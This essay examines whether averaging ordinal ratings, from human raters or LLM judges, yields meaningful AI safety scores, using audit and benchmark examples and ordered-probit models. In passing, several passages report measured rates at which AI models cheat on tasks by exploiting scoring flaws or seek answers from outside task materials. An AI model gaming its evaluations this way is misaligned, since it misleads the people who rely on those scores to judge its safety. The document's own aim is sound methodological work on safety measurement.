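# Averaging ordinal ratings into AI safety scores: when the numbers can be trusted, and the alternatives

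## How ratings are turned into safety scores

An AI safety score is a number that sums up how dangerous, dishonest or otherwise unsafe an AI system is, or how well the company behind it manages such risks. Many of these scores start as ordinal ratings, whose categories have an order but no stated distance between them. For example, a rater might call an answer "slightly harmful" or "very harmful", or grade it from A to F or from 1 to 10. Whoever compiles the results then converts the categories to numbers and averages them. This is cardinal treatment, which means doing arithmetic on ordered categories as if the gap between 2 and 3 represented the same amount of harm as the gap between 4 and 5.

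Some of the raters are people. Seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine AI companies in six categories for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* in The Straits Times.

Other raters are language models, called LLM judges. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched an open-source testing tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, simulates a scenario for the model being tested, and a judge model then scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge in the current version scores each dimension of behaviour from 1 to 10. When a user runs the same scenario several times, the software takes the mean of the scores by default.

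Models also rate themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model) includes automated interviews in which Mythos 5.1 rated its sentiment about its circumstances. Its ratings hardly changed between interviews, though it often added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. A tester can ask a model to rate its own harmfulness in the same way.

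### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. A relabelling changes the numbers but keeps their order. For example, five categories of harm numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could be renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the ratings would record exactly the same judgements.

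On an interval scale, the distances between values are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 25, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. Shifting the zero or changing the unit, which replaces x with ax + b for some positive a, preserves the scale's information. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would distort the distances.

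Interval scales are harder to come by in AI safety, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has a candidate. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier marks each reply as safe or unsafe. The lab took the results of 81 models on 400 requests and fitted a Rasch model to them. This is a formula that gives each AI model a number θ and each request a number z, and puts the probability of a safe reply at

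p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

Here θ is a latent variable, a continuous quantity that analysts infer because they can't observe it directly. One might call it the model's resistance to harmful requests. Each increase of 1 in θ multiplies the odds of a safe reply by about 2.7 on every request. For a request with z = 0, values of θ of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to safe replies 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, so equal steps in θ are unequal steps in percentages. All this holds only as far as the formula fits the replies, and no finite θ describes a model that answered all its items alike, as one of the 81 models did.

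A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. The number of harmful requests a model answers is on a ratio scale, because zero means none and 20 is twice as many as 10.

### From one answer to a published score

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. The chatbot first refuses, then explains in general terms how such attacks work. A rater has to score the reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

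In a common model of how a rater chooses a rating, the reply has some degree of harmfulness, which is the latent variable, and the rater has four thresholds that divide it into five categories. If harmfulness runs from 0 to 100 in invented units and the rater's thresholds are at 10, 20, 50 and 90, a reply at 45 falls between the second and third thresholds and gets a 3. A reply at 21 would also get a 3, while a reply at 19 would get a 2. The ratings preserve only the order of replies that fall in different categories.

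The next step is to treat the number 3 as a quantity, which assumes **equal steps** between categories. With the thresholds above, the midpoints of categories 2, 3 and 4 are 15, 35 and 70. Moving from 2 to 3 covers 20 units of harm and moving from 3 to 4 covers 35, but the coding counts each as 1. In practice, nobody sees the thresholds, so nobody can work out the right spacing from the ratings. The numerical values are a convention, as they are when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) turns an A into 4.0 and an F into 0.

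Now a second rater reads the same reply. She agrees about how harmful it is, but her thresholds lie at 5, 15, 40 and 80, so she gives it a 4. The average is 3.5, half a point above the first rating, only because the second rater is stricter. Averaging over raters assumes **the same thresholds for all raters**. Language models used as judges can also have different thresholds. *Petri*, an online set of notes on Anthropic's tests, describes an audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which three models from different providers scored each transcript and the final figure was an average over all scorers and all investigations. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's thresholds, but a 4 from one judge can still mean a different level of harm than a 4 from another.

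The second average is taken over the prompts in a safety test. It assumes **comparable items**, so a 3 for the reply about the wireless network has to represent as much harm as a 3 for a reply about a nerve agent, and the mix of prompts has to be worth averaging over. The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how strongly the mix can affect the averages. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of each model, drawn from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A judge model, Claude Mythos 5, scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions with a maximum of 10, and the published figures are means over all investigations. The judge scored nearly every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance received a score for harmful sexual content. A dimension that few scenarios touch will therefore have a low average for any model. Anthropic acknowledges that this often makes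 the absolute values hard to interpret, and regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

Averages of this kind also don't separate how often a behaviour occurs from how severe it is. According to the company's own chart captions, a lower number means a lower "rate or severity" of the behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the online notes, puts Claude Mythos Preview's average for cooperation with misuse at about 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 10. An average of 1.05 could come from a model that scores 2 in one transcript out of 20 and 1 in the rest, or from a model that scores 10 in one transcript out of 180 and 1 in the rest. Most people deciding whether to release a model would want to know which of these patterns produced its average.

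The last step combines the averages for different dimensions into one published score, which requires **meaningful weights**. EuroSafeAI, which tests language models for political bias and social harms, explains in *Research Output* that it scores each dimension from 0 to 100 and combines them with equal weights into an overall grade. Under equal weights, a loss of ten points on one dimension cancels a gain of ten on another, and someone has to justify that trade-off. Equal weights also don't give each dimension equal influence on the ranking. If models range from 20 to 90 on one dimension and from 80 to 85 on another, the first will largely determine the ranking.

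Some developers publish the dimensions side by side instead of combining them into a single figure, but often still summarise them in a headline claim. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the automated audit, which is a claim about order. In the later card Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Calling the regression "slight" is also a claim about its size, which is meaningful only if the distances between points on the judge's scale are meaningful.

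Meridian Labs advises Petri's users to focus on differences between runs more than on absolute scores, because a judge is fairly consistent within one set of scoring instructions even if it is not perfectly calibrated across dimensions. It adds that changing those instructions between runs invalidates the comparison. The advice helps if the judge is too strict by the same amount with both models, because subtraction removes that error. But subtraction still assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The same half-point fall in the average could come from many transcripts moving from 2 to 1 or from a few moving from 9 to 4.

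### Single items and summed scales

In the stricter sense, which goes back to the psychologist Rensis Likert, a Likert scale is the sum of the scores on many questions about one underlying trait, each with five ordered answers. A questionnaire on a chatbot's honesty might have ten statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and give a total between 10 and 50. Each statement is a Likert item, although people often call any question with five ordered answers a Likert scale.

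The distinction between a single item and a total matters because arguments for averaging often concern totals. A total of ten five-point items has 41 possible values, while a single item has five. Random errors on separate questions tend to cancel in the total. Uneven gaps between categories also partly cancel if they fall in different places, such as between 3 and 4 on one question and between 1 and 2 on another. None of these benefits apply to a single item. They are smaller for a total if all ten questions share the same distortion, for instance because raters save the top category for catastrophes, and they depend on the questions all concerning one trait.

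Most of the safety scores described so far rest on single items. In Anthropic's audit, for example, the judge scores "misaligned behavior" directly, as a catch-all dimension. Averaging that score over 4,100 transcripts makes the mean more precise and justifies the narrow error bars, but the mean still rests on one item. A Petri user who wanted a summed scale would have to build one, after reversing some of the dimensions, because a high score is bad on most of them and good on a few, such as "admirable".

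### Ratings and counts

Many safety results are counts, and the objections to averaging ordinal ratings do not apply to them in the same way. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes the rate at which models cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives that rate as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The second model cheated about five times as often, and relabelling cannot change that ratio, because the figures are proportions of events rather than numbers someone chose. But the ratio does depend on which events one counts. The same two models completed the tasks without cheating 99.2% and 95.9% of the time, which makes them look nearly identical.

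Counting also requires a verdict on each case, and that verdict is often a rating reduced to two categories by a single threshold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers a test of whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original study had two human annotators and GPT-4 rate responses on a four-level ordinal scale, but the lab's data record each response as correct or incorrect. For a related test, the data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page come from a program that looks for refusal phrases. Such a program could well count the answer about the wireless network as a refusal, because it opened with a refusal before explaining the attack.

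Cheating can validly be counted at different thresholds, and the choice of threshold can greatly change the count. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for attempts to obtain answers from outside a task's own materials. On the environments that recent models shared, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. On a large family of coding tasks, cheating that earned a reward occurred in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and in 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Anthropic declined to compare the attempt rates of models that had trained on different environments. Such a comparison would assume that the items are comparable, an assumption that matters even when the data have no ordinal scale.

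*Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a composite score that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis builds from counts. The index draws on five evaluations, four of them public and one the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under adversarial techniques. It uses the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second percentage, a model that refused everything would rank first. The company included only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which makes a yes-or-no verdict much easier to defend, and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

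Each refusal counts as one refusal, so the worry here is the weights rather than equal steps. Artificial Analysis averages the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the first because of the nature of the harms. If the first had twice the weight of the second, a model could make up for refusing two more harmless requests in every hundred by refusing one more harmful request in every hundred. We cannot tell from these percentages whether that is a fair trade, or how bad the remaining failures were. Two models that each answer 1% of the harmful requests get the same refusal rate, even if one gave away something trivial and the other a working recipe.

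## What would make an average of ordinal ratings meaningful

The usual case against averaging ordinal ratings goes back to Stevens (1946). *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* argues that each kind of scale permits only certain statistics. Its criterion is invariance, which means that a statistic should still pick out the same case after the scale is renumbered in a way that preserves its type. Renumbering an ordinal scale only has to keep the order, so the case in the middle stays in the middle and the median is permissible. The case at the mean is only sure to stay at the mean if the renumbering has the form ax + b, so a mean requires an interval scale.

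The criterion needs refining, because converting inches to centimetres also changes a mean, yet the mean is still meaningful. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, avoids this problem by applying the test to statements instead of statistics. A statement is empirically meaningful on a scale if no renumbering that the scale permits changes whether it is true.

Applied to safety ratings, the argument has four premises:

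1. The numbers on an ordinal scale carry only the order of the categories.
2. Any relabelling that keeps the order is therefore as good as the original.
3. A conclusion that depends on the choice of labels is not a conclusion about the thing rated.
4. Comparisons of means can depend on the choice of labels.

For example, suppose a rater scores three replies from each of two AI systems on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). We then relabel category 2 as 3 and category 3 as 3.5, and keep the other numbers the same.

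| System | Original ratings | Mean, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean, labels 1, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Switching from the original labels to the new ones gives B the higher average harm instead of A. Which mean is higher depends only on where category 2 lies between 1 and 5. A's mean is a third of the way up that range. The usual coding puts category 2 a quarter of the way up, so A's mean is higher. If category 2 were more than a third of the way up, B's mean would be higher. We can't determine the correct position of category 2 from the six ratings.

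B has the worse median under any relabelling, because its middle rating is a 2 and A's is a 1. But A's median would still be 1 if its worst reply had been rated 2 instead of 5. Most people who test AI systems for safety would not want a statistic that leaves out how bad the worst third of the replies were.

### Do ratings carry only order?

A rater who sees the digits 1 to 5 knows that they are evenly spaced, and may try to use them that way. If she succeeds, her ratings carry information about distance, which squeezing 3, 4 and 5 together would destroy. Stevens accepted people's judgements that two intervals are equal as a legitimate method, but thought it was difficult to find procedures that equalise the units. Raters who aim for even spacing may not achieve it. A safety team could check by asking them whether the gap in harm between two replies is as large as the gap between two others,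 and comparing the answers with the ratings.

Carifio and Perla go further in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, claiming that studies have shown Likert's response format to produce interval data, and that marks on a 100-millimetre line between "always" and "never" can approximate ratio data. The line's length is on a ratio scale, but Hand points out that a rating on it may match the underlying quantity only in order. A mark at 60 millimetres need not represent twice as much of that quantity as a mark at 30.

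They were responding to *Likert scales* (Jamieson, 2004), a short commentary on research in medical education. Jamieson holds that researchers cannot presume that the intervals between response categories are equal. She recommends medians, modes and the percentage of answers in each category, along with tests that use only ranks or frequencies. Following a group of surgeons who had written on statistical errors, she argues that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", and that assigning integers to the words doesn't change this. She does not rule out treating ratings as interval data, but wants researchers to justify doing so. She also passes on a test, that anyone who treats a score of 3 as an interval measurement should be able to answer the question "3 what?" The θ in the HarmBench analysis passes, because its unit is a fixed change in the log-odds of a safe reply. It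 is much harder to name a unit for a judge's score of 3 for misaligned behaviour.

Carifio and Perla's main defence is of summed scales, which they argue have properties that single questions lack. In their view, a total over at least eight reasonably related questions is interval data, and researchers should analyse a single question only very rarely. This defence would not cover most of the safety scores described earlier, because they rest on single items.

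Adding up answers doesn't remove the dependence on labels either. If the ratings in the table were answers to a three-question form, A would total 7 and B would total 6 with the usual labels, but after the relabelling A would total 7 and B would total 9. If the questions are closely related, a pattern such as 1, 1, 5 should be uncommon, so reversals should be rarer. That is a good reason to prefer a summed scale, but whether it holds depends on the actual pattern of answers.

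### Is every relabelling equally good?

The labels 1, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 look contrived, and it seems excessive to treat them as being as valid as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) recounts a related objection by the statistician John Tukey. Because the scale types are absolute, a scale that is almost interval has to be treated as ordinal, and the analyst has to ignore nearly everything known about its spacing. Tukey thought this was dangerous because all knowledge is ultimately based on some approximation.

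I think this is right as far as it goes.

 

Knowing only part of the spacing between categories can be enough to settle a comparison. In the example, A is worse on average if the step from 1 to 2 covers less than a third of the distance from 1 to 5, whatever the other steps are. For the rater described earlier, with thresholds at 10, 20, 50 and 90 on a harm scale from 0 to 100, the midpoints of categories 1, 2 and 5 are 5, 15 and 95, so the first step covers a ninth of the distance. The first step could be far larger on a scale where 1 means a clean refusal and 2 means any breach, so whoever compares the averages has to know which kind of scale the raters used.

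A more radical objection comes from operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman developed in the 1920s. It defines a quantity by the procedure for measuring it, so there is no underlying quantity for the numbers to misrepresent. Hand illustrates this with ten rocks, numbered 1 to 10 according to which rocks scratch which. A new rock gets the number of the softest of the ten that is harder than it. If the procedure captures only order, it makes no sense to average hardness. But an operationalist can average the numbers, because other researchers can reproduce the result with the same ten rocks and use it to predict the average for other samples. Relabelling isn't a concern, since the procedure gives each rock one number.

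By the same reasoning, the mean score in Anthropic's audit is a well-defined quantity for anyone who runs the same judge with the same instructions on the same scenarios. But it then measures only how this judge scores this set of transcripts, and drawing conclusions about safety from it requires a further argument. Hand accepts that such measures are useful if they predict other things well. A safety team could therefore check whether models with lower averages cause fewer incidents after release, and whether a different set of labels would predict those incidents better.

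A similar problem arises when counts are used to measure something else. Hand discusses measuring hunger by the amount of food someone eats. The amount is on a ratio scale, but its logarithm would be an equally justified measure of hunger, so for that purpose the amount is at best ordinal. Likewise, a model that cheats on 4% of tasks cheats twice as often as one that cheats on 2%, but it is not necessarily twice as untrustworthy.

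### Lord's football numbers

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) uses a parable to argue against the idea that a conclusion which depends on the labels must be worthless. The numbers on football shirts form what Stevens called a nominal scale, meaning that they tell the players apart but have no meaningful order. In the story, a retired professor sells these numbers from a vending machine stocked with 100 quadrillion of them. The freshmen complain that their team's 1,600 numbers are too low and that the sophomores are laughing at them.

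The professor objects that football numbers must not be added, but a statistician adds them anyway. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. The standard error for a sample of 1,600 is 16.0/√1,600 = 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is 10 standard errors below the machine's. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts the probability of such a gap below 1%. The statistician concludes that the freshmen's numbers were probably not a random sample. The professor objects that the numbers aren't even ordinal, and the statistician replies that this doesn't affect the calculation.

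Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, answered that football teams use numbers only as convenient symbols. If the shirts carried arbitrary shapes instead, nobody could compute a mean. Once the freshmen care whether their numbers are high or low, the numbers are no longer just a way to identify players.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) give what seems to me the better reply in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. They argue that the test is about the vending machine, not the players. Machines can differ in how strongly they favour low numbers, and mixing the output of two machines in equal parts gives a mean halfway between theirs. From this and some further conditions, they derive an interval scale of bias, with the mean as its measure. The statistician was therefore using an interval statistic for an interval property. They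 also report that Lord conceded a year later that researchers should use nonparametric statistics to reach an unambiguous conclusion about a property that is at best ordinal.

A significance test on a judge's scores resembles the test of the machine. It can show that two versions of a model produce different distributions of scores, which helps a developer who wants to know whether an update changed anything. But the answer to whether the change made the model more harmful can depend on the labels.

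### Robust tests and reversed means

Norman (2010) defended the usual methods on practical grounds in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*. He argued that studies going back to the 1930s show that common techniques such as analysis of variance and correlation are robust, so researchers can use them on small samples, non-normal data and Likert ratings without fear of a wrong answer. Carifio and Perla cite simulations that support a similar conclusion for the F-test, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. They add that nonparametric tests are more likely to miss weak effects. Even Stevens allowed that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", though he warned that the means are in error to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal.

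Robustness in this sense concerns how a test behaves once someone has chosen the labels. Suppose the ratings in the example came from 3,000 replies per system, with 2,000 ratings of 1 and 1,000 of 5 for A, and 3,000 ratings of 2 for B. With the usual labels, A's mean is higher by 0.33, which is nearly 10 standard errors. After the relabelling, B's mean is higher by 0.67, or about 19 standard errors. Both tests correctly detect a difference between means, but they give opposite answers about which system is worse, and more data would only make each result more significant.

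Simulations can estimate how often such reversals happen. The reversal in the example requires one system with a mix of extreme ratings and another with consistently middling ones. If the only difference between two groups of students is that one is slightly more satisfied throughout, most reasonable labels will rank them in the same order. Reversals are a greater concern in safety testing, because testers are looking for systems that are usually harmless but occasionally terrible.

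Matt Williams points out in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) that the assumptions behind a statistical test rarely include a level of measurement, although the level can affect whether they hold. He advises researchers to check those assumptions rather than limit themselves to the statistics Stevens listed for each level. This is sensible advice for choosing a test, but even if every assumption holds, a tester who averages ratings still has to justify treating the gap between 4 and 5 as equal to the gap between 1 and 2.

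### Axioms tested on data

One answer is to test whether harm has the structure of a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell, whose views Hand summarises, treats the claim that an attribute is quantitative as a scientific hypothesis, which can't be established just by assigning numbers according to a consistent rule. Harm could still be a quantity even though two harms can't be laid end to end like rods. Temperature is generally regarded as quantitative, although temperatures don't add up when objects are put together. On this view, anyone who averages harm ratings as measurements relies on the hypotheses that harmfulness is a quantity and that the ratings are a linear measure of it.

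Conjoint measurement, which Tukey and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce helped to develop in the 1960s, offers a way to test the first hypothesis using only judgements of order. It requires a thing that depends on two factors. Suppose the harmfulness of a reply about hacking depends on how much detail it gives and on the target. Raters say only which of two replies is more harmful, or that they are equally harmful, and they make these two judgements:

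- A hint about hospital networks is as harmful as an outline about home networks.
- An outline about hospital networks is as harmful as full instructions about home networks.

If the two factors add, the first judgement means that moving from a hint to an outline adds as much harm as moving from a home to a hospital, and the second means that moving from an outline to full instructions adds that much too. The two steps in detail therefore add equal harm, and nobody had to rate anything on a numerical scale to show it.

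The assumption that the factors add can be tested against the judgements. If full instructions are more harmful than an outline for one target, they must be more harmful for every target. A second condition, double cancellation, involves three levels of detail, a, b and c, and three targets, p, q and r. If a with q is at least as harmful as b with p, and b with r is at least as harmful as c with q, then a with r must be at least as harmful as c with p. This follows from adding the inequalities a + q ≥ b + p and b + r ≥ c + q, then cancelling b and q on both sides. When conditions of this kind hold, together with some technical ones, the result is an interval scale.

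The method is hard to apply. Human judgements are noisy, so a violation may mean that harm is not additive or only that a rater slipped. The factors may also interact, with detail mattering a great deal for one target and hardly at all for another, and then the simple sum fails. If the tests succeed, they yield a scale value for each reply, and the tester can replace each category's label with the average scale value of its replies. Those averages might turn out to be close to evenly spaced, but the tester would have measured the spacing rather than assumed it.

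### A model of the latent variable

A statistical model can estimate the distances between rating categories from an assumption about how the ratings arise. Suppose the harmfulness of a system's replies follows a bell curve, and a rater's thresholds divide it into categories. If 50% of the replies get a 1, 34% get a 2 and 14% get a 3, the first three thresholds must lie at about 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the average reply, so categories 2 and 3 are about equally wide.

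Suppose instead that the logarithm of harmfulness follows the bell curve, so that a few replies are far more harmful than the rest. The same percentages now put the thresholds at about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and category 3 is nearly three times as wide as category 2. Both versions fit the ratings exactly. Data from more systems can show that a model fits badly, for instance because no single set of thresholds works for all of them. But we can't use them to distinguish between these two versions, since one is a stretched copy of the other. Choosing between them requires something else, such as evidence about the damage that each kind of reply causes.

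Hand even suggests that latent variables are really constructs, defined by their relationship to the observed data. Analysts can still use them, as the HarmBench analysis does with θ. But a latent-variable model supports comparing the systems' estimated positions on the latent variable, and does not show that the average of the original labels is a good substitute.

### A stipulated loss for each category

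The last option is to decide what the numbers should be. The psychologist Louis Guttman, in a passage that Velleman and Wilkinson quote, wrote that "Permission is not required in data analysis" and that researchers instead need a loss function to minimise. He meant the penalty for a poor fit between a model and the data. For instance, the mean minimises the sum of squared distances from the ratings, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. A safety tester can apply the idea more directly by stating how bad it is for a reply to fall in each category.

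Let L₁ to L₅ be the losses for the five categories, and p₁ to p₅ the proportions of a system's replies that fall in them. The average of the losses is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄ + p₅L₅,

which is the expected loss from a reply drawn at random from the test. Relabelling is no longer harmless, because different numbers express a different view of how bad the outcomes are. If a harmless reply has a loss of 0, the losses also state an exchange rate between categories, as these three sets do for the systems in the example:

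| Losses for categories 1 to 5 | Replies rated 2 that are as bad as one rated 5 | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 20, 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 1 |
| 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 4 |

A is worse whenever one extremely harmful reply counts for more than three replies in category 2. The usual coding from 1 to 5 gives the same ranking as the first row, so anyone who uses it to measure loss must accept that four replies in category 2 are as bad as one in category 5. Many people would find that absurd if category 5 includes working instructions for a weapon. They might agree that A is worse and still reject the average, because with other data it would let a system offset a catastrophic reply with a few slightly better ones.

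Expected utility theory provides a standard way to find out what losses someone accepts, which is to offer her a choice between two systems. The first system's next reply will certainly be in category 2. The second system's next reply will be in category 5 with probability q and harmless otherwise. If she is indifferent when q is 1%, her loss for category 2 is 1% of her loss for category 5. The choice between B and A is of this kind, with q equal to one third. If her answers to several such questions are inconsistent, she has reason to reconsider them before anyone uses the numbers.

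The resulting scale represents the tester's values, and a regulator and a developer could reasonably choose different losses. An expected loss is therefore only as justified as the losses used to calculate it. It is also still affected by differences in raters' thresholds and by the mix of prompts. If the tester publishes the proportions in each category alongside the losses, readers who disagree with the losses can at least substitute their own and see whether the ranking changes.

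## Errors from averaging, shown by models of rating thresholds

Testers can estimate the distances between categories, instead of assuming them, by fitting a statistical model of how the ratings arise, usually an ordered-probit model. We can also use this model to find out when averages mislead, by inventing two systems, working out what ratings they would get, and checking whether the average ratings put them in the right order.

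### The ordered-probit model

Suppose raters score the safety of a chatbot's replies from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe). The latent variable is then a reply's safety, which is assumed to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the chatbot's replies, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The four thresholds, also called cut-points, are τ₁ to τ₄.

The share of replies that get a particular rating is then the area under the curve between two thresholds. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x, the probability of rating k is

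P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ).

The first term is the share of replies below the category's upper threshold, and the second is the share below its lower threshold. Category 1 has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and category 5 has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) gives a simple example with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and thresholds at −1 and 1. The share of ratings in the category between those thresholds is Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

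Fitting the model means working backwards from the percentage of ratings in each category to the thresholds, as in the earlier bell-curve example. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the differences between systems together, usually by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

The latent variable has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every threshold and mean would leave the predicted ratings unchanged, and so would doubling every threshold, mean and standard deviation. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, usually by giving one system, the baseline, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The software then estimates the thresholds, the other systems' means and, if the analyst allows it, their standard deviations. A system with an estimated mean of 0.3 is estimated to give replies that are, on average, safer than the baseline's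 by 0.3 of the baseline's standard deviation.

With five categories, each system supplies four independent proportions, because the fifth follows from the others. Two systems supply eight proportions for six unknowns (four thresholds, one mean and one standard deviation), so researchers can detect a bad fit, which they can't do with a single system.

### An inversion with equal steps

Now take two invented systems, with thresholds at −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. System A's replies have a mean safety of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. System B's have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 3, so B is safer on average but much less consistent. The probability that a reply from A gets a 1 is Φ((−1.5 − 0.5)/1) = Φ(−2), or 2.3%. For B it is Φ((−1.5 − 0.8)/3) = Φ(−0.77), or 22.2%. The other shares follow in the same way:

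| System | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.3% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 15.0% | 69.1% | 4.44 |
| B | 22.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 60.5% | 3.78 |

B has the higher mean on the latent variable, but A has the higher mean rating, by two thirds of a point.

The cause is the crowded top category combined with the unequal spread. Every reply above 0 gets a 5, whether it lies at 0.1 or at 6. About 34% of B's replies lie above 2, against 7% of A's, but they get the same 5 as replies just above 0. B's wider spread also produces unusually unsafe replies, which can be rated as low as 1 and so pull its average down.

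The thresholds in this example are exactly 0.5 apart, but equal spacing is not enough to make the average reliable, because the first and last categories have no outer limit.

An ordered-probit model can recover the right order from the percentages in the table. A's cumulative shares put the lowest and highest thresholds at −2 and −0.5 on a standard normal distribution, 1.5 apart. B's shares put them at −0.77 and −0.27, only 0.5 apart. If the thresholds are the same for both systems, B's standard deviation must be three times A's. In units of A's standard deviation, A's mean is then 0.5 above the top threshold and B's is 0.27 × 3 = 0.8 above it.

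This works only if the analyst lets the standard deviations differ. A model that forces them to be equal can fit B's lower ratings only with a lower mean, so it gets the order wrong, just as the average does. Models of this kind usually assume equal standard deviations, so switching to an ordinal model would not by itself prevent the inversion.

The average ratings may still rank the two chatbots correctly. Raters called 22% of B's replies dangerous and only 2% of A's, and most developers would rather release A. In the latent mean, B's extraordinarily safe replies offset its dangerous ones, which is a strange way to judge a chatbot. The inversion is an error if someone reads the average ratings as estimates of the latent means, but that doesn't make B the better system. B's lead on the latent variable also depends on assuming a bell curve, which the ratings can't test above the top threshold.

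### False alarms, misses and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, used examples of this kind to make the general case against averaging. They use "metric model" for any analysis that treats the category numbers as measurements, such as a t test, which compares two means. They checked every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". All those that analysed ordinal data (68 articles, according to Vuorre's workshop notes, *Ordinal Models*) had used a metric model.

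A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* plots the mean rating against the latent mean for groups with different standard deviations. Pairs of groups on it illustrate three errors. In a false alarm, the latent means are equal but the mean ratings differ. In a miss, the latent means differ but the mean ratings are equal. In an inversion, the two are in opposite orders. The invented scale above can produce all three if we compare A with other systems whose standard deviation is 3:

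| System | Latent mean | Standard deviation | Mean rating | Error in the comparison with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 4.44 | |
| B | 0.8 | 3 | 3.78 | Inversion |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 3.64 | False alarm |
| D | 2.56 | 3 | 4.44 | Miss |

Liddell and Kruschke found the same errors in trends and in interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Errors in interactions can occur even if every group has the same spread. Suppose safety training raises a model's latent mean by 1. With a standard deviation of 1 and the same thresholds, a model that starts at 0 goes from a mean rating of 3.97 to 4.75, but a model that starts at 1 goes only from 4.75 to 4.97. The training appears to help the first model more than three times as much, although it helped both equally. This problem affects any comparison of improvements between a weak model and a strong one that is near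 the top of the scale.

They also report that averaging over several ordinal questions "does not solve or even ameliorate these problems". This contradicts Carifio and Perla's defence of summed scales. Ten questions with the same thresholds would indeed give A an average of 4.44 and B 3.78, with less random error.

The claim seems too strong when ratings crowd opposite ends of the scale on different questions. Suppose a second, more demanding question has thresholds at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A would average 1.56 on it and B would average 2.51. Over the two questions, A would average 3.00 and B 3.14, matching the order of their latent means. Few safety questionnaires balance easy and demanding questions in this way, and a single question can't.

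Real data can produce inversions too. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) presents star ratings of two films for which a t test and an ordered-probit model find strong differences in opposite directions. The ordered-probit model reproduces the distribution of stars much better. A reader objected that one film had about ten times as many ratings as the other. He also found it counterintuitive that one film had the lower latent mean when it differed from the other mainly in having a larger share of four-star ratings and a smaller share of one-star ratings. Kruschke replied that there are many reasons not to judge a film's quality by the latent mean alone, including that the standard deviation shows how consistently reviewers reacted and that reviewers chose which films to rate.

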